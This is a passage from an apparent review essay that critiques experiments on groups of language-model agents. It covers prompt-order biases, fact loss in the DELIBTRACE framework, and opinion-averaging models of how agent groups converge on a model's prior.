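Real gaps can be much larger. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its place on the page for the other 0.21. Huang notes that the figure rests on incomplete data because some replies were unusable. Asking opposite questions can also miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no such gap, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

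These effects were largest when a model was close to undecided and disappeared when its opinion was firm. This complicates experiments on group discussion, which tend to use contested questions such as Wan and colleagues' moral cases. A model can have a firm opinion on a question that divides people, but when it is undecided, a single YES or NO may depend more on the prompt than on any leaning.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often four families of models gave the same answer when the prompt changed but its meaning did not. For each question, their consistency score is the share of prompt versions that produce the most common answer.

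| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Questions of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average over all seven kinds of change | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinions were less stable than factual answers, but the order of the options mattered far more than the type of question. With four options the score cannot fall below 0.25, so 0.328 is close to the score the models would get if they chose by position and ignored the content. All of these answers came from runs at temperature 0, so an experimenter who repeated one prompt would have got nearly the same answer every time and might have taken it for a settled view.

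Some apparent leanings may be habits of choosing a particular label or position. *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that models' survey answers become more evenly spread after correction for the order and labels of the options. If a model answers YES only when YES is listed first, a group that ends on NO has not overcome a prior leaning.

The practical remedy is to vary the form of the question and report how the answers change. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asks each question in five ways, including as a neutral choice between A and B, as a yes-or-no question, and as a statement to agree or disagree with. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test designed to give stable conclusions across equivalent wordings. For group discussions, a simple approach is to report match rates separately for questions where the model's evidence-free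 answer stays the same after rewording and questions where it changes. If groups return to the model's leaning, they should do so more reliably on questions where rewording doesn't change that leaning.

Even a stable one-word answer may not be a fair comparison for a discussion, because agents write out their reasons, and doing so can change a model's answer even when it works alone. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compares direct numerical answers with answers that follow a written justification, and describes the second kind as closer to ordinary use. The comparison would be fairer if the model, working alone, wrote a paragraph like the agents' and that paragraph were coded the same way.

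A model may also behave differently in conversation than when it answers alone. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked agents for their preferences on nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola, and then paired them to talk. Agents with similar preferences often ended in strong agreement, but agents with opposed preferences rarely disagreed outright, and most of their conversations ended somewhere neutral. If models generally converse this way, a difference between the group's majority and the model's direct answer may come from a tendency to avoid disagreement as much as from evidence.

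### Coding what the agents ended up thinking

A test that allows only YES or NO can't record a neutral final position. Wan and colleagues told their agents that they could express uncertainty, but GPT-5 had to label every message YES or NO. In one published example, a woman plans to let her boyfriend miss their holiday rather than remind him again to renew his passport. One agent first calls her wrong and later describes itself as "more in the middle", saying that her choice isn't wrong but that it would slightly prefer one last warning. The paper describes this as a reversal of stance, but a reader could just as well call the agent undecided.

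The coding prompt is also ambiguous. It asks how the writer would answer the question, but it also tells GPT-5 to choose YES if the writer supports "the action in the question". When the question is "Is the author wrong?", a message that supports the author should count as a NO, but a coder that applied the rule about support too literally would record a YES. Human annotators found the agents' stances clear in 98% of the posts they checked, but those posts came from agents instructed to argue for a given side, before any discussion had made their views less clear.

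Small changes to an annotation prompt can affect the results as much as changes to the question. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. Restructuring the prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings, but replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a measured share and how to correct it. Their setting is a model that marks answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for YES and NO. Suppose a coder recognises 90% of true YES messages and 70% of true NO messages. If 30% of messages are really YES, it will report 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%. Given a sample that people have also coded, the experimenter can estimate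 the two success rates and work backwards:

true share = (reported share + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.30

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the same formula to judgments about which of two options people prefer.

This corrects the overall share of YES but not the match rate, which depends on which agents are on each side in each group. If the coder gets the majority wrong in 10% of groups, equally often for matches and misses, a true match rate of 0.80 will be measured as 0.74. Errors that depend on the coder's own answer are worse. If the coder shares the underlying model's leaning and codes unclear messages as the answer it would give itself, it will report groups as closer to the model than they are.

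One alternative is to score each message on a scale instead of labelling it YES or NO, which preserves intermediate positions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues did this in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) using sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is. Sentiment is an imperfect measure of stance, though, because a warmly worded message can still argue against a proposal.

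The rule for which agents count can also change the result. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle, with one agent for each person's first answer. Shao scored people and agents with the same code, then repeated the comparison under two alternative rules about participation and submitted answers. Under both, full consensus was more common among agents than among people, by about 34 percentage points with the model in chat mode and about 44 in reasoning mode.

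Huang's experiment suggests that coding free text can be very reliable if the coder may also answer that a message takes no side. Models stated their decisions in their own words, and judge models from two families coded them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge coded the response as taking a side and the other coded it as taking none.

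## The DELIBTRACE experiment: groups given different facts

Wan and colleagues built DELIBTRACE, a testing framework that tracks individual facts through a discussion between agents that know different things. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, they use it to argue that groups of agents lose important facts as they talk, and that the agreement they reach is anchored in the underlying model's prior tendency. Their evidence that groups lose facts is strong, but their evidence about the model's prior tendency is much weaker, because they compared each group with a model that had read the whole case.

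### Cases, facts and assigned sides

The 710 moral cases come from Scruples, a collection of Reddit posts. Each had drawn more than 20 participants and divided their opinions. Wan and colleagues asked "Is the author wrong?" about each post. For the news cases, GPT-5 picked articles likely to cause controversy and wrote a yes-or-no question about each, which produced 1,044 issues.

GPT-5 then broke each text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense on their own. It extracted an average of 31.6 facts from a moral case and 47.0 from a news story, then cut these to 11.8 and 15.8 by merging similar facts and deleting marginal ones. It labelled 7.6 and 8.2 of the remaining facts as critical, meaning they could influence whether the answer is YES or NO. Human annotators asked to pick the critical fact from a pair agreed with GPT-5 76.7% of the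 time. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so the labels are only a rough guide to which facts matter.

Next, GPT-5 arranged the facts into four overlapping sets, each meant to resemble what one person might know about the event. On average, a news fact appears in 1.3 of the four sets, compared with 2 for a moral fact. The news stories are therefore the harder test of pooling, because more of their facts appear in only one set.

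Each agent received one set of facts and a side, YES or NO. Its opening post had to defend that side and mention every fact in the set. In each of three rounds, the agent then read other agents' latest posts and rewrote its view in one paragraph. It was instructed to keep its known facts as far as possible but was allowed to change its mind.

Wan and colleagues tested three communication layouts. In a fully connected group, every agent read every other agent's posts. In a chain, agents read only their immediate neighbours' posts. In a binary tree, each agent exchanged posts with at most one agent above it and two below. A fact can move only one link per round, so in a chain of six agents, a fact known only at one end cannot reach the other end in three rounds.

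The paper doesn't give the number of agents in a group. Its worked example includes an "Agent #6" that holds the fourth set of facts, so that group probably had at least six members, and some of them must have shared a set. The paper also doesn't explain how Wan and colleagues chose which agents started on YES and which on NO. If one side usually started with more agents, the final majority may simply be the one the experimenters created.

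In the main experiment, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash. None of these was its developer's strongest model when the paper appeared in June 2026.

### How often the groups matched the model

The table compares the groups' final stances with the underlying model's direct answers. It also gives the percentage of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's last post.

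| Model and layout | Moral: match | Moral: Brier | Moral: critical facts left | News: match | News: Brier | News: critical facts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fully connected | .734 | .198 | 46.5% | .742 | .224 | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1, tree | .723 | .193 | 35.3% | .731 | .191 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1, chain | .756 | .179 | 36.0% | .752 | .181 | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fully connected | .676 | .228 | 76.7% | .587 | .237 | 64.8% |
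| Gemini 3 Flash, tree | .697 | .208 | 77.4% | .658 | .222 | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, chain | .706 | .200 | 77.5% | .648 | .224 | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, fully connected | .693 | .289 | 78.3% | .696 | .274 | 71.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, tree | .656 | .223 | 77.2% | .720 | .212 | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, chain | .680 | .209 | 78.1% | .731 | .199 | 70.9% |

Wan and colleagues report that match rates generally fall between .65 and .76. That range excludes the lowest rate, .587, which came from fully connected Gemini groups on news questions. Sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so this rate is clearly below most of the others. The majority in these groups opposed the model's direct answer to news questions about four times in ten.

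Both fully connected Qwen groups have Brier scores worse than the 0.25 that an even split would get, even though their majorities matched the model on about 70% of questions. This is probably because the groups were nearly unanimous, which makes the score much worse when the majority differs from the model. Complete unanimity on the moral cases would have produced a score of 0.307, close to the actual 0.289. Qwen chains matched the model about as often on those cases but scored 0.209, so more of their agents must have disagreed with the majority.

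### Is the model's answer a prior?

Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion often pulls a group towards the position the model already favoured. But the model had all the evidence when it gave its direct answers, so a match rate of 0.73 fits both the leaning explanation and a fair amount of successful pooling.

GPT-5 removed or merged more than half of the extracted facts before dividing the rest among the agents, but the model answering alone saw the original description. It therefore had details that no agent knew, which may explain some of the mismatches.

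For the moral cases, it is hard to say what a prior would be. The question is always "Is the author wrong?", so without the stories, a consistent model would give the same answer to all 710 cases. Any difference between its direct answers must come from what it read in the stories. The model may well have stable values that affect how it judges them, but a single reading of the full story can't separate the effect of those values from that of the facts. The news questions are more specific, so answers given without evidence would be informative, but the paper doesn't report any.

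It also has no correction for chance. Suppose the model and the groups each answer NO on 71% of questions, but their answers are otherwise unrelated. They will match on 0.71² + 0.29², or 59%, which is about the lowest rate in the table. If each answers NO on 86% of questions, they will match on 76%, about the highest. The paper doesn't give the share of NO answers for the model or the groups, so we can't tell how much of the agreement depends on the particular case and how much on a general tendency to answer NO (or YES).

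Knowing how often the majority matched the model's answer before the discussion would also help. If Wan and colleagues assigned the sides evenly and without regard to that answer, the opening majorities would have matched it about half the time, and a rise to 70% would be a substantial movement towards it. If the starting sides were uneven, the opening rate could have been almost anything, and discussion might have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

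Two results in the table are some evidence against pooling as the source of the matches. If groups matched the model because they combined their facts, those that kept more facts should have matched more often. But GPT-4.1 groups kept far fewer critical facts than the others and had the highest match rate in every layout. Chains also matched the model more often than fully connected groups in five of the six comparisons, even though facts travel more slowly along a chain.

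I would not put much weight on these patterns, however, as most of the differences between layouts are within sampling error.

 The three models may also differ in how often they say NO, and so in how often they would match by chance.

### Facts that disappear from the discussion

Groups lost between 21.7 and 72.7 percentage points of their critical facts over three rounds. The smallest loss was in fully connected Qwen groups on moral cases, and the largest was in GPT-4.1 chains on news. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 72.4, which is the figure for GPT-4.1 trees.) The retained facts were also more general than the lost ones. GPT-5 rated them 2.73 on average, compared with 2.33 for the lost facts, on a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly abstract).

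To test whether messages caused the loss, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their own posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On news, these agents lost 19.2 points of critical facts, compared with 67.8 in fully connected discussion. Repeated rewriting therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss, and the rest appears only when agents read one another. Limited space could explain the rest, since an agent in a discussion has many more points to address but still has only one paragraph. Giving agents messages of the same length on an unrelated topic would test whether crowding alone is enough to cause it.

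After the opening post, an agent's prompt contains its own previous post and those of the agents it hears from, but not its original list of facts. If every agent leaves out a fact in the same round, no agent can recover it later.

However, agents in a fully connected group can't have missed the facts. The opening posts together mentioned essentially all the critical facts, and every agent read all the posts before its first revision. In the factory example, all four agents would hear about the permit, the machine, the contractor and the flood before any of them reconsidered. If such a group still ends on the wrong answer, the cause is how the agents weighed the facts or what they did afterwards. A match rate after the first round would be especially useful here, but Wan and colleagues compare only the final stances with the direct answers.

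A fact can also keep influencing an agent after the agents stop mentioning it. A factory agent that has read about all four problems might switch to NO and write only that too much has gone wrong. DELIBTRACE would record all four facts as lost, although the agent's vote reflects every one of them. The fact counts measure how much evidence the agents still mention, not how much they have used.

GPT-4.1 groups may have lost the most facts partly because GPT-4.1 writes the shortest summaries. When Wan and colleagues asked the models for brief descriptions of 100 news articles, GPT-4.1 averaged 86.6 words, Qwen 133.3 and Gemini 145.7.

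Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, of 60.5 to 84.8 points, but their measure penalizes learning. It divides the number of an agent's own facts that it still mentions by the number of facts in either its original set or its latest post, so mentioning a fact learned from another agent lowers the score. In the paper's example about the expired passport, one agent starts with six facts and ends up mentioning two of them, plus one learned from the others. It has kept a third of its facts but scores 2/7, or 28.6%. Even perfect pooling would look like a severe loss, because an agent that remembered all its own facts and learned everyone else's would score about 50% on a typical moral case and 32% on a typical news story.

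Fact counts also leave out why the same agent changed its mind. It became more sympathetic to the argument that the woman had reminded her boyfriend often enough and that he should live with the consequences. Wan and colleagues attribute changes like this to persuasion after the facts have dropped out of the discussion. That may be right, but the agent is also responding to an argument about responsibility, and a moral discussion can reasonably change someone's mind without adding a fact.

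The group-level losses seem to affect what a reader could learn from the discussion. GPT-5 judged whether the facts still present anywhere in a group would give a significantly wrong impression of the event. The share of groups whose remaining facts were judged misleading rose from 31.0% after one round to 64.5% after three on moral cases, and from 33.9% to 58.4% on news. Groups that retained fewer facts were more likely to leave a misleading account, though the correlations were modest, at −0.26 for moral cases and −0.31 for news. No human annotators checked these judgments, and a misleading account can still point to the same YES or NO answer. Even so, the agents' final posts would often be a poor basis for understanding the case.

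### Easy cases that groups get wrong

A smaller experiment gives better evidence against pooling. Wan and colleagues selected 100 moral cases on which human judges almost all agreed and which a single model judged correctly after reading the full story. When groups discussed these cases, the majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. That figure presumably averages several runs or excludes some cases, since one run over exactly 100 cases would give a whole number. With about 100 cases, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way.

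A correct full-evidence answer was available in this experiment, but the groups did worse than a single reader. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that groups return to the model's direct answer. About a fifth of the groups did not end on the direct answer, even though it was right in every case in this sample.

Wan and colleagues attribute the errors to lost facts, but they don't report whether the groups that went wrong had lost more facts than the groups that stayed right. The assigned sides are another possible cause. An agent told to argue that a blameless author is wrong may continue to believe it, and several agents who start on that side can reinforce one another. An experimenter could separate these causes by keeping the assigned sides but giving every agent the complete story. If those groups made the same errors, dividing the facts could not be the cause.

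### Personas and mixed models

In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues instructed each agent to consider other views carefully and to change position only when sufficiently persuaded. They also tested open-minded agents, instructed to revise their views readily, and stubborn agents, instructed to keep theirs unless the evidence was overwhelming. The stubborn agents remained much more divided at the end, but the number of facts that survived hardly changed.

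Stubborn agents lost about as many facts as the others but didn't converge as the others did, which makes it less likely that agents fall back on a shared leaning because they have forgotten their evidence. The agents' instructions evidently affected agreement more than the loss of facts did. The paper doesn't give match rates for the persona variants, so it is unclear whether the stubborn groups' majorities matched the model's direct answers less often or were merely smaller.

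Wan and colleagues also mixed models on the news stories. Groups that combined GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo had 35.7% of their critical facts left after three rounds. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash had 59.8% left, which they take as a sign that diversity slows the loss. But groups running only on Gemini kept 61.9% to 64.8%, and groups running only on Qwen kept 70.2% to 71.5%. When GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen each run in their own groups, their average is between 53% and 56%, depending on the layout, so the groups that mixed them did only slightly better. Most of the advantage over the all-GPT groups probably comes from including Gemini and Qwen, which drop fewer facts.

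Mixed groups could be a good test of the leaning explanation. On questions where GPT-4.1 and Qwen give different answers when asked directly, an experimenter could change how many agents run on each model and see whether the majority answer changes too. Wan and colleagues measured only the facts that survived and how similar the agents' posts became.

### Later work on lost facts and convergence

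At least on questions with a correct answer, losing facts harms a group's answers less than one might infer from the DELIBTRACE figures. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable patient information among GPT-4o agents so that no two agents held the same private fact. They scored how completely the system could reconstruct the full set of facts, and whether it answered a multiple-choice medical question correctly.

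| Medical questions | Reconstruction, all facts together | Reconstruction, facts divided | Accuracy, all facts together | Accuracy, facts divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts are enough to answer | .882 | .580 | .943 | .878 |
| Private facts are also needed | .887 | .583 | .910 | .797 |

Reconstruction fell by about 34% on both sets of questions, while accuracy fell by 6.9% on the first and 12.4% on the second. The second set is the better test of pooling, because the agents need one another's facts to answer. The fall in accuracy there, about 11 percentage points, is a real loss but much smaller than the fall in reconstruction.

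The likely reason is that a narrow question depends on only a few facts. In a related test, Wan and colleagues took 100 cases where the system had answered correctly despite keeping some planted false information. They asked it for a broader clinical assessment, covering diagnosis, alternatives and treatment. In 43% of cases, the resulting plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. A verdict on somebody's conduct may depend on as much of the background as a broad assessment does, so lost facts could matter more in the moral cases than in multiple-choice medical questions.

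Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, found a similar narrowing in discussions among five agents. They used 40 short news cases, drawn from 20 Reuters reports, and compared several ways of organizing the exchange. When the agents repeatedly pooled their contributions, they increasingly made the same claims and took similar positions on them, but the group covered fewer distinct claims. When agents passed contributions from one to another, the group covered more distinct claims, but the agents had fewer of them in common. Herun Wan is a co-author, so this isn't independent confirmation, and the study doesn't compare the groups with the model's direct answers.

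In *The Deliberative Deficit*, by contrast, Flechtner (2026) finds that agents' answers moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's answers in real citizens' assemblies usually move closer together. The paper reviews 1,980 five-agent discussions on 12 topics from such assemblies, using 11 model configurations. The agents rated statements about each topic and ranked possible policies before and after they talked.

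The agents in the two experiments started from different positions. Flechtner's groups began with only about a third of the diversity found in human assemblies, which left them little room to converge. Wan and colleagues told their agents to defend YES or NO, which may have pushed many of them away from the position they would have chosen. Some of the convergence in DELIBTRACE may therefore be agents giving up positions they held only because the prompt assigned them. The studies also measure disagreement differently. DELIBTRACE uses one yes-or-no question and Flechtner uses ratings of thirty related statements, and a group can agree on the question while its members' ratings spread out.

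## Whether the outcome depends on the agents' starting opinions

If the agents in DELIBTRACE were merely giving up the sides the prompt assigned them, those sides should have had little effect on the groups' final positions. If the agents were averaging the opinions they heard, the assigned sides should have largely decided the outcome. An experimenter can find out which happened by running the same discussion many times with different starting opinions.

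### The slope test

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of opinion averaging in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own. Suppose three agents rate a claim at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. If each agent weights all three opinions equally, they will all be at 50 after one round. If the third agent had started at 95, they would all have ended at 55. In a larger network, agreement takes more rounds and some agents have more influence than others, but the final opinion is still a weighted average of the starting ones.

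The test plots each group's final average rating against its starting average, the same kind of plot Perez and colleagues used for their chains of rewrites. The slope is 1 if groups average their opinions, and 0 if the model's leaning moves them all to the same final average. For a yes-or-no question, the share of agents answering YES can replace the average rating.

Real groups may do a little of both. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, describes this with the same kind of three-part mixture as *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*:

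agent's next opinion = γ × (weighted average of the opinions it hears) + (1 − γ − η) × (its own starting opinion) + η × *p*

Here *p* is the model's prior, the opinion it gives when asked alone. η (eta) is the strength of the pull towards that prior in each round, and γ (gamma) is the weight an agent gives to the other agents.

Let *m*₀ be the group's average at the start and *m*\* its average once opinions have stopped changing. If every agent has the same total influence on the others, exchanging opinions doesn't change the group's average. Averaging the equation over all agents therefore gives

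*m*\* = γ*m*\* + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀ + η*p*

Moving the *m*\* terms to one side and dividing by 1 − γ gives

*m*\* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, where κ = η/(1 − γ)

This κ, which is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, is the share of the final average that comes from the model's prior, and 1 − κ is the slope of the line. Yang calls the change in the group's average, *m*\* − *m*₀ = κ(*p* − *m*₀), the bias.

Suppose γ is 0.5, η is 0.1 and the model's prior is 20. Then κ is 0.2, so a group that starts at 80 ends at 68 and a group that starts at 30 ends at 28. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40, a slope of 0.8. If γ rises to 0.8 and the pull stays the same, κ rises to 0.5, and the two groups end at 50 and 25. In this model, agents that give more weight to one another's opinions end up closer to the underlying model's prior, because they give less weight to their starting opinions and the other agents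 are all pulled toward the same prior.

The bias can be misleading without the slope, because a group that happens to start at the model's prior will keep the same average however strong the pull toward that prior. A slope near 1 can be misleading too, because it also occurs when no agent changes its opinion. To show that agents averaged their opinions, the experimenter must also show that those opinions converged.

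### Settled facts

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 each received a persona and a starting opinion about a claim, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and described its own reaction, which a separate model converted into a number. The 15 topics ranged from global warming to whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, and all had known answers. Each topic appeared once as a true claim and once as a false one.

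The agents' opinions were evenly spread at the start, so the average was 0. After the discussions, the average was −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones. Agents that reported their opinions ten times without talking to anyone also tended to move towards the truth. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the agents have a strong inherent bias towards accurate information, which persists across different starting opinions.

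In their own tests of different starting opinions, all on global warming, the outcome depended on the wording of the claim as well as on the starting opinions. When every agent began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, the average fell from +2 to −1.3. When every agent began by strongly disagreeing that global warming is real, it rose only from −2 to −1.2. The agents held the same false belief in both cases, but they abandoned it when that meant disagreeing with the claim and mostly kept it when abandoning it meant agreeing. If the model's own opinion is at the correct end of the scale each time, κ is about 0.8 for the hoax wording and 0.2 for the other. Both groups ended on "disagree", which suggests that the agents tend to reject claims as well as favour the truth. Huang found similar effects in models asked moral questions. Starting opinions also mattered, since a group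 with eight deniers and two believers did move towards accepting that global warming is real.

Yang repeated this kind of test with newer models and a wider range of claims. The groups had six to ten agents, who mostly gave their opinions as numbers from 0 to 100. The table shows the bias, averaged over five runs for each combination of model and claim.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
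|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the first four claims, the groups ended within 1.5 points of their starting average, and Yang reports slopes close to 1. On the last two, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved far towards rejecting them. The slope for Claude on the flat Earth was −0.07, so the starting opinions had essentially no effect. On its own, Claude rated the claim at about 2, and its groups started at about 48 on average. If κ is 1, the formula predicts a bias of −46, and Yang measured −46.2.

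The flat-Earth result has another possible explanation. The model's prior is almost at the bottom of the scale, so agents that kept lowering their ratings for any reason would stop near it because they couldn't go below 0. Yang therefore also used facts whose correct values lie between the ends of the scale, and started groups at averages of 15 and 90. If both groups end near 71 when the true value is 71, one has moved up and the other down, which the scale's limits can't explain. The table gives the slopes, averaged over three runs.

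| Fact, with the model's own answer | Qwen 3.7 Max | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on the Earth's surface, 71% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Water in the human body, 60% | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Oxygen in the air, 21% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups moved to the model's own answer from both above and below on all three facts, so the scale's end points can't explain every case of convergence on a prior. Gemini groups stayed close to their starting averages each time. The figures in between are less certain. GPT-5.5's slope of 0.72 has a standard deviation of 0.36 over only three runs, so it might reflect a mix of averaging and leaning toward the model's own answer, or runs that went different ways.

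Yang presents these results as a re-analysis of Chuang and colleagues' finding, but they come from a new experiment on different models. Yang argues that Chuang and colleagues conflate averaging on debatable claims with a pull towards the prior on settled facts. This criticism is only partly fair, because Chuang and colleagues tested no debatable claims and list that among their limitations. A stronger challenge to their finding is that Gemini groups showed almost no pull towards the prior, even on the claim that the Earth is flat, so the bias towards accuracy is not a general property of language-model agents.

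### Truth or the model's opinion

When a model knows the right answer, a group that moves towards the truth also moves towards the model's leaning. Taubenfeld and colleagues separated the two effects with their 2024 retraining experiment. They had an agent with Republican views answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained the open model Mistral 7B on the resulting 2,000 answers. After the training, the Republican agent, the Democratic agent and the agent with no assigned politics all rated climate change as less serious in debates than they had before. A bias towards accurate information would not explain this shift, because the training gave the model no new evidence about the world.

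The original debates, which used GPT-3.5, also don't fit the idea that agents average their starting opinions. When the agent with no assigned politics held a view close to the Democrat's, the Republican moved more than the Democrat, and neither partisan's average rating ever crossed that agent's. The partisans met near the middle only when the model's own view was there. Each result is an average of 40 debates between agents with different life stories, so a few odd personas are unlikely to explain it. But the debates covered only four topics, and these models are now several generations old.

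Brockers and colleagues did a similar retraining experiment with Mixtral, another open model, using Telegram messages about climate change. They made five versions, each trained on 725 messages expressing one level of agreement that climate change is important, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They estimated the opinion towards which each version's agents drifted, and found that it moved steadily towards agreement as the opinion in the training messages did. Agents given the "strongly disagree" position only through a prompt still drifted towards agreement, while those running on the version trained to disagree drifted towards disagreement. At least on this topic, training can therefore change where a discussion ends up in a way that a prompt often can't.

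### Separating the influences on an opinion

A slope near 0 shows that groups reach the same opinion wherever they start, but it doesn't explain why. The model may have an opinion on the topic, or it may tend to agree with whatever statement the experimenter gives it. Brockers and colleagues designed their main experiment to tell these explanations apart. Two agents discussed a statement for five rounds, starting from every combination of five levels of agreement. The experiment covered twelve topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, and six models, with 25 discussions for each combination.

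Their model of the change in an agent's opinion after each round has four parts:

- The interaction effect moves the agent towards the other speaker's current opinion.
- The topic bias moves it towards a fixed opinion on the subject, which the researchers estimate from the data.
- The agreement bias moves it towards "strongly agree", whatever the statement.
- The anchoring bias moves the agent that speaks second towards the opinion its partner had at the start.

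Each part is proportional to the distance between the agent's opinion and the point that opinion moves towards, and each can weaken as the discussion continues. To separate topic bias from agreement bias, the researchers measured agreement with each statement and its negation, much as Huang did with opposite questions.

In all six models, topic bias alone explained more of the changes than any other single part. Agents also drifted towards roughly the opinions that the models gave when asked alone, which supports the leaning explanation. Agreement bias was about as strong as topic bias in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative in Qwen 2.5 7B, which tended to disagree. Anchoring had very little predictive power.

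Interaction tended to have a larger effect than topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models tested. But these models also changed their opinions least, and Brockers and colleagues note that the effect of interaction looks large partly because the biases are small. Grok agents stayed about as far apart as they had started, so they are unlikely to have influenced one another much. The models also differ in developer, training and hosting, any of which might account for the result, so it doesn't show that more capable models respond more to other agents.

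### Contested questions

Findings conflict most on topics about which people disagree. Yang found that groups of agents average their opinions on remote work, social media and nuclear power. Yazici and colleagues studied similar topics, including remote work, and found that starting opinions hardly affected the outcome.

Each group had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote to their neighbours in a network for 80 rounds. Each agent started for, against or neutral. The prompts specified how agents should average opinions. "Self-confident" agents were to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored each message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

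The agents came to agree. In 315 experiments, the standard deviation of their opinions shrank at about the speed that DeGroot's model predicts from the network and the weights, and averaged 0.083 at the end. But the model predicted poorly where the groups would end. Its forecasts of whether a group would finish for, against or neutral were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With only "for" and "against" to choose from, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

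The 32% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When 20 agents receive random opinions, their average usually starts within about 0.1 of neutral, so groups differ little in the starting averages that their final opinions could reflect. The forecasts' typical error of 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale is more informative because it shows that groups often moved far from their starting average.

A further 150 experiments tested this better by starting most agents on the same side. On bitcoin, groups that started mostly against it tended to stay there, while groups that started mostly in favour could still end up against. On veganism the pattern was reversed, with groups drifting towards approval. The same model and procedure produced opposite drifts on different subjects, so a general tendency to agree or disagree cannot be the sole cause. Yazici and colleagues show these results only as charts of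 starting and final opinions, so there is no slope to compare with Yang's.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* ran discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Adding a pull towards a shared opinion to the averaging model reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. At each step, the pull had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, while the agents' starting opinions had a weight of at most 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of them.

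In Yang's terms, the long-run slope is the weight on the starting opinion divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the pull. On gun control, the slope is 0.12 for Llama, 0.01 for Gemma and 0 for Qwen. No model's slope exceeds 0.12 on any topic. These rough figures assume all agents are equally influential, and the paper warns that the pull may also reflect the prompts or errors in scoring the posts. Still, the estimated slopes are far below 1 even on gun control, which is a contested question.

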